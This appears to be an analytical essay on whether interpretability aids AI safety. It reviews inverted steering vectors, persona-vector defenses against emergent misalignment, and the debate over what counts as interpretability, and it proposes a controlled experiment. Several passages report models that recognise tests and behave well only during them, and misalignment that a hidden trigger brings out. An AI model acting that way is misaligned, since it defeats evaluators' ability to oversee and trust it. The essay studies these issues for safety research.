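The failures so far involve vectors that do what their labels suggest when added to a finished model. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes difference-of-means vectors that do the opposite. They separate texts that show a concept from texts that don't, but adding them reliably makes the model show less of the concept, and subtracting them makes it show more.

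These vectors act on attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A vector counts as inverted if it meets three conditions. It must detect the concept well, so that a text with the concept nearly always scores higher along the vector than a text without it. Its effect in the wrong direction must be large, and that effect must grow fairly steadily with strength over the range where the model's output stays usable. Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, across five concepts that included short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction.

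Researchers already knew that steering can have the opposite of its intended effect on individual inputs, sometimes on as many as half of them. Earlier work had linked this to vectors that detect their concept poorly. An inverted vector detects its concept well but still steers the wrong way on average, so a defender can't catch it by checking the label or testing the vector as a classifier. It is the clearest example in this area of a correctly labeled vector that does the opposite of what its label suggests.

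Torop and colleagues also found a way to spot these vectors without generating any answers. They steer one head and look at heads in later layers that detect the same concept, each with its own difference-of-means vector w. For a later head with output g, they compute

response = mean(g·w with steering − g·w without) / spread of g·w across ordinary inputs

Suppose the scores g·w normally have a spread of 2, and adding the vector to the earlier head lowers them by 1 on average. The response is −1/2 = −0.5, and the later head looks as it would if the concept were absent. When most later heads respond this way, the vector is probably inverted and the defender should flip its sign.

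An established method steers the heads that best detect a concept. Adding the correction improved its results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The experiments share models and concepts, so they aren't 30 independent tests, but this is a much broader record than four datasets or two traits. It is the best evidence here that looking inside a model can predict what an intervention will do.

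How far it carries over to persona defenses is uncertain. The experiments steered single heads or groups of heads in finished models, whereas preventative steering adds a vector to a whole layer's output during training. Nobody has tested an inverted "evil" vector in preventative steering, but it would probably cause the failure that Drake and Eberstadt observed. Adding the vector would make the model less evil while it trained, and training would compensate by shifting the model's weights toward evil.

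Inverted vectors would also fail a simpler test, which is whether adding the vector to the model brings out the trait. According to Grant and colleagues, defenders typically choose vectors this way. The response measure doesn't require generating and judging answers, which matters when a model has hundreds of heads to screen. Computing it takes labelled texts and a program, and nobody has to work out what any head does. Torop and colleagues treat the pattern in later heads as a symptom of inversion and do not claim that it explains why some vectors are inverted.

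## What the controls show about the claim that interpretability helps safety

Someone who points to persona-direction defenses as proof that interpretability helps safety could be making any of three claims:

- Origin: interpretability research produced a defense that works.
- Advantage: this defense is better than those available without interpretability.
- Trust: interpretability tells a developer when the defense will work and when it will fail.

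None of these implies the others. Inoculation prompting sometimes works well, but Grant and colleagues say that fully explaining its mechanism is an open problem, so a defense can work before anyone knows when to trust it. And a good theory of persona directions might correctly predict that steering will be less effective than training on a few hundred harmless examples.

### The evidence each claim needs

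The origin claim requires experiments showing that the defense works and that the choice of direction matters, with random vectors as the control for the second point. It also requires historical evidence that interpretability research led people to a method they would otherwise have missed, since no control can test that.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) grades research by how precisely it specifies an action and how much evidence supports the action's usefulness. The standard is lenient about a method's history, since work in the top group can draw on either its own interpretability insights or those of earlier papers. One example is representation fine-tuning, an alternative to LoRA inspired by interpretability findings. Preventative steering would meet this standard easily. But evidence that an action is useful isn't evidence that the idea behind it is right. Preventative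 steering protects models even at strengths where its usual explanation does not fit the measured error.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks proposes a test of the advantage claim in *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*. He wants researchers to choose a task whose goal doesn't mention interpretability and "beat non-interp baselines in a fair fight", with the same limits on data for every method. His own work shows how hard it is to establish such a win. He and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Their method found units inside a language model that seemed to respond to gender and removed them, so that the classifier had to rely on profession. They compared this method with the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later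 learned that deleting the gendered words and training an ordinary classifier was competitive with their method. Someone may yet find an equally simple substitute for a persona vector.

Which defense works best can depend on whether developers may change the training data. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists stopping emergent misalignment "without changing training data" among the tasks on which researchers could measure progress. That condition rules out mixing in safety data, the black-box defense that roughly matched steering on the 7-billion-parameter model in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison. The KL penalty leaves the data unchanged, so it becomes steering's main rival, and steering's clearest advantage over it is that the penalty also blocked harmless learning. But mixing in safety data took only about 270 extra conversations in that comparison, so a developer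 who can add them has little reason to leave the data unchanged.

The condition is more realistic when nobody can collect better data, such as when every available example contains the same misleading cue. Even then, beating black-box methods in an experiment is only a first step. *Pando*, a benchmark that tests interpretability methods on purpose-built models, treats this as a sanity check because a method that fails it probably isn't ready for auditing real systems.

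The trust claim needs support from accurate predictions. Google DeepMind holds that research contributing a method has to beat simpler methods, while research contributing understanding has to produce falsifiable predictions that come true. For a defense, those predictions must be made before training, include some cases where the defense fails, and be more accurate than a developer's guess after a short trial run. Drake and Eberstadt write that their account predicts the success of concept ablation fine-tuning on insecure code, but they already knew of that success when they proposed the account, and explaining a known result is much easier than predicting one.

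### The sceptics' case

One objection is that taking a difference of averages is a supervised statistical method, and that using it on a neural network's activations doesn't amount to understanding the network.

Marks comes close to this view, although he works on interpretability. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, he defines interpretability as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation, so a probe used only as a black-box classifier doesn't count. He does not say whether persona vectors qualify, but a vector that a script computes and adds during training seems not to qualify.

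Marks also doubts that labelled steering vectors will win a fair comparison. He argues that if developers can see a bad behaviour in a model's outputs, they can usually train it away by ordinary means. His example is a sycophancy vector built from contrasting demonstrations. The argument also applies to defenses. The developer could add the helpful answers used to build a persona vector directly to the training mix, so the vector contains no information that the developer lacked. Still, methods that use the same information can differ greatly in effectiveness. When Grant and colleagues turned inoculation prompts into vectors, the vectors protected the model far better than the prompts had.

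Marks nevertheless includes emergent misalignment among the problems that might suit interpretability, provided that the training data stay fixed. This fits poorly with his general rule, because anyone can detect ordinary emergent misalignment by asking the model eight questions. His argument applies much better to misalignment that appears only after a hidden trigger, since developers can't easily train away behaviour they have never seen. If persona directions have an advantage over prompts and safety data, models with hidden triggers seem a good place to look for it, but researchers have hardly tested steering on them.

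The other objection is that although persona vectors work, their success doesn't support attempts to reverse-engineer models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticise attempts to trace a model's behaviour to specific neurons and circuits. They compare this to forecasting the weather by tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can work with might fill a paragraph. Such an explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks arise.

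Misalignment that appears only after a cue illustrates the article's point about rare cases, though the article does not discuss persona vectors. "Training strengthened an evil persona" is a short and useful explanation, but nobody could infer from it that asking for answers formatted as Python strings would bring the misbehaviour back.

Hendrycks and Hiscott say that progress on safety doesn't require mechanistic understanding, and they recommend representation engineering, which identifies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Grant and colleagues cite the 2023 paper that introduced representation engineering as a source for their difference-of-means vectors. Hendrycks and Hiscott would therefore expect a persona vector to work, and its success gives no support to the search for circuits.

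They also call representation engineering a "top-down" kind of interpretability. So these critics of the field's main programme would count the labelled recipe as interpretability, whereas Marks, who belongs to the field, probably would not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines mechanistic interpretability more strictly, as producing explanations that are, among other things, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Unlike a vector, Grant and colleagues' account of the training gradient is an explanation. It is also falsifiable, because their own deletion experiment contradicted its simplest version.

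Another complaint is that results like these distract researchers from understanding models. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that a field that scores itself on both understanding and intervention will end up caring only about intervention. Persona defenses show how easily intervention can succeed without understanding. Nadaf eliminated misalignment with a projection, and that result would look the same whichever theory of emergent misalignment is true.

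### The proponents' case

Proponents reply that finding structure inside a model, testing it and using it is interpretability, however simple the tool. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that people who regard interpretability as mere analysis have "defined the field too narrowly" if they place the step from analysis to improvement outside it. Beckmann and Butlin also treat persona vectors as part of mechanistic interpretability.

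This reply has some force, since nothing in a pile of labelled activations suggests looking for a trait along a direction.

However, Potts's wide definition also covers the free-form, ad hoc analysis behind many past improvements in AI. If nearly any study of how models behave counts as interpretability, the origin claim is almost bound to be true, and a success is weak evidence about whether to fund work on model internals in particular.

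In August 2025, Potts wrote that he had no success story to offer on safety. He discusses an episode in which GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's outputs, and developers fixed it by improving later training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step involved studying the model's activations.

Later that year, Google DeepMind described a case that was closer to a success. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model was good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not outperform it. In a talk about the DeepMind team's change of approach, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic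 Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the same case to argue for simple methods tied to concrete safety goals.

The case supports the advantage claim better than emergent misalignment does, because realistic data for this problem are very hard to construct. It gives much less support to the trust claim. Google DeepMind says that the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of the model, and that the main result was an application. The team also says that its broader programme is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that the label is unimportant.

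The proponents get more support from the fact that several vectors completely stopped the model from saying it was in a test, yet did not bring out the hidden misbehaviour. A label and an average were therefore not enough to identify the useful vector, and the researchers had to examine what the candidates did. But picking whichever vector produces the most misbehaviour would bias the measured rate upwards, and Google DeepMind warns against optimising for that result. A random-direction control would help here too, by showing how much misbehaviour a random disturbance of the same size causes.

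### What each possible result would mean

Testing the same defense with different directions has four possible results. The table shows how each would affect the three claims.

| Result | Origin | Advantage | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions work as well | Loses most of its support | Loses, since any disturbance would do | Theories based on a persona lose |
| Unlabelled components work as well | Holds only if access or decomposition counts | Can hold only against methods that leave activations alone | Unaffected |
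| Only labelled vectors work | Gains on a wide definition | Still depends on beating prompts and added data | Unaffected |
| Only inspected features work | Gains on almost any definition | Gains over mechanical recipes, but not yet over black-box methods | Gains if inspectors chose before training |

The first result would have a precedent in saliency maps, which purport to show the parts of a picture that an image classifier relied on. Marks discusses them, as do Hendrycks and Hiscott. The maps looked convincing until researchers produced very similar ones from networks with random weights. If random vectors protected models as well as the evil vector does, the persona would likewise be irrelevant to the protection. Proponents could still study why disturbing a model protects it, and the explanation might be valuable, but it would be a different discovery from the one they had claimed.

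Grant and colleagues' experiments make this result unlikely for preventative steering on openly evil data. The question is more open for projection, because random directions are a weak control there.

Unlabelled components that worked as well as the labelled vector would weaken the persona account only if they lay far from that vector. Proponents of the claim that interpretability helps safety could point out that Drake and Eberstadt describe directions from principal components as "interpretability-derived". Sceptics would answer that principal component analysis is older than neural networks, and that computing a component is not enough to understand it.

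Current evidence fits the third result best, although no study has tested all the alternatives together. In that case, the two camps would agree on the facts but disagree about how to divide the credit between the labels and the discovery of the persona. Google DeepMind drew a similar division from its own research on sparse autoencoders. It found them useful for discovering unexpected things in a model, but it recommends building a dataset once there is a clear target to study. On that view, interpretability helps mostly before the defense is built.

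The fourth result would be hardest for Hendrycks and Hiscott to accept, since they hold that higher-level analysis is often enough and that detailed inspection can mislead. They could still object that a program chose BLOCK-EM's features, so the inspection may not have involved understanding. To answer that objection, people who read what the features respond to would have to choose better features than such a program does. Vetter and colleagues compared choosing by reading only with choosing at random.

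Even a clear result in the table leaves most of the trust claim untested, because a defense can work even if nobody knew it would. Testing that claim requires written forecasts of whether a defense will work.

### The missing comparison

A single experiment could test the four results and collect the forecasts. A suitable starting point is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA on Chua and colleagues' bad medical advice. In Kaczér and colleagues' runs, weak preventative steering removed most of the misalignment in this setup with little loss of narrow learning, so the alternatives could do much worse.

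The experimenters would add vectors of equal length, all at the same layer, during training. They would use addition because random vectors are a fairer control for addition than for projection.

| Arm | What the experimenters use | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 |
| Labelled vector | Evil answers minus helpful answers | 1 |
| Shuffled labels | The same pairs, with exactly half of them flipped | 19 |
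| Random vectors | Fresh draws | 19 |
| Off-trait vectors | Sycophancy, hallucination, politeness, pirate speech, formality | 5 |
| Unlabelled components | The average change from harmful fine-tuning and the first 19 principal components of the changes | 20 |
| Inspected component | One of those 20, chosen in advance | No extra runs |
| Prompt | Inoculation prompting | 1 |
| KL penalty | A penalty on changes in output probabilities | 1 |

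The comparison includes a KL penalty because a prompt alone would be too weak a baseline for testing the claimed advantage. Another arm could add selected safety data, with its results reported separately because it changes the training set.

Each defense would get eight pilot runs for tuning. For a vector, that allows four strengths with each sign. Both signs need testing because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and the wrong choice could make misalignment worse. The prompt would get eight wordings and the penalty eight weights. Without equal budgets, the experimenters might tune their favourite method carefully and run the controls at whatever strength made that method look best.

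They would also need to decide beforehand how to choose a setting. One reasonable rule is to pick the setting with the lowest misalignment rate among those that keep at least 90% of the narrow learning and produce no more incoherent answers than the undefended model. Without the learning requirement, a vector could score best by stopping the model from learning anything. A defense with no setting that meets both conditions would count as a failure.

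The final runs would use new test questions and three training seeds, shared across all arms. There would be 528 pilot runs and 201 final runs. At the 15 minutes per run that Grant and colleagues needed, a small team could afford the training, which would take just under eight days on one data-centre processor, not counting the time to generate and judge answers.

Scoring should keep the three outcomes apart:

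- For broad misalignment, the judge would score answers to Betley and colleagues' 48 fixed questions, with and without a system prompt that resembles the training data. Reports would give the rate as a share of all answers and of coherent answers.
- For narrow learning, a different judge would check answers to new health questions for specific medical errors, so that the broad and narrow scores don't come from the same ratings, as Nadaf's did.
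- For coherence, the experimenters would report the share of incoherent answers separately for general and medical questions.

The inspected arm needs no extra training because all 20 components will have their own runs. Before those runs begin, readers would look at the texts that lie furthest along each component in both directions, then choose one component. If they chose at random, they would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the most protective one. A program would also choose a component, by steering the original model along each one and counting bad answers. The third choice would be the component with the largest variance. If all three methods led to the same component, reading the texts would have added nothing, however well the defense worked.

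The same runs could test whether Grant and colleagues' gradient cosine or a short trial better predicts how well each vector works. The experimenters would rank all 64 vectors by each method beforehand. For the short trial, they would use pilot models saved a tenth of the way through training. Most random vectors will probably fail in much the same way, so their order means little. The off-trait vectors and the components would show which method predicts better.

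Sceptics and proponents should also write down in advance what they expect and what they would count as interpretability. Otherwise, if an unlabelled component did well, proponents could credit interpretability and sceptics could credit statistics, and neither side would have made a prediction that the result could prove wrong.

This design gives everyone the word "evil" at the start, so testing whether interpretability is needed to discover the trait would take a blind version. Google DeepMind describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it. Similarly, one team could prepare a dataset that causes some broad trait and keep the trait secret. Two other teams would then train an undefended model on it and try to name the trait, one using activations and the other using only the model's answers. Each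 would build a labelled vector for its guess and train a defended model. If the team with only the answers protected its model just as well, inspecting activations would have been unnecessary even for discovery, at least for that trait.
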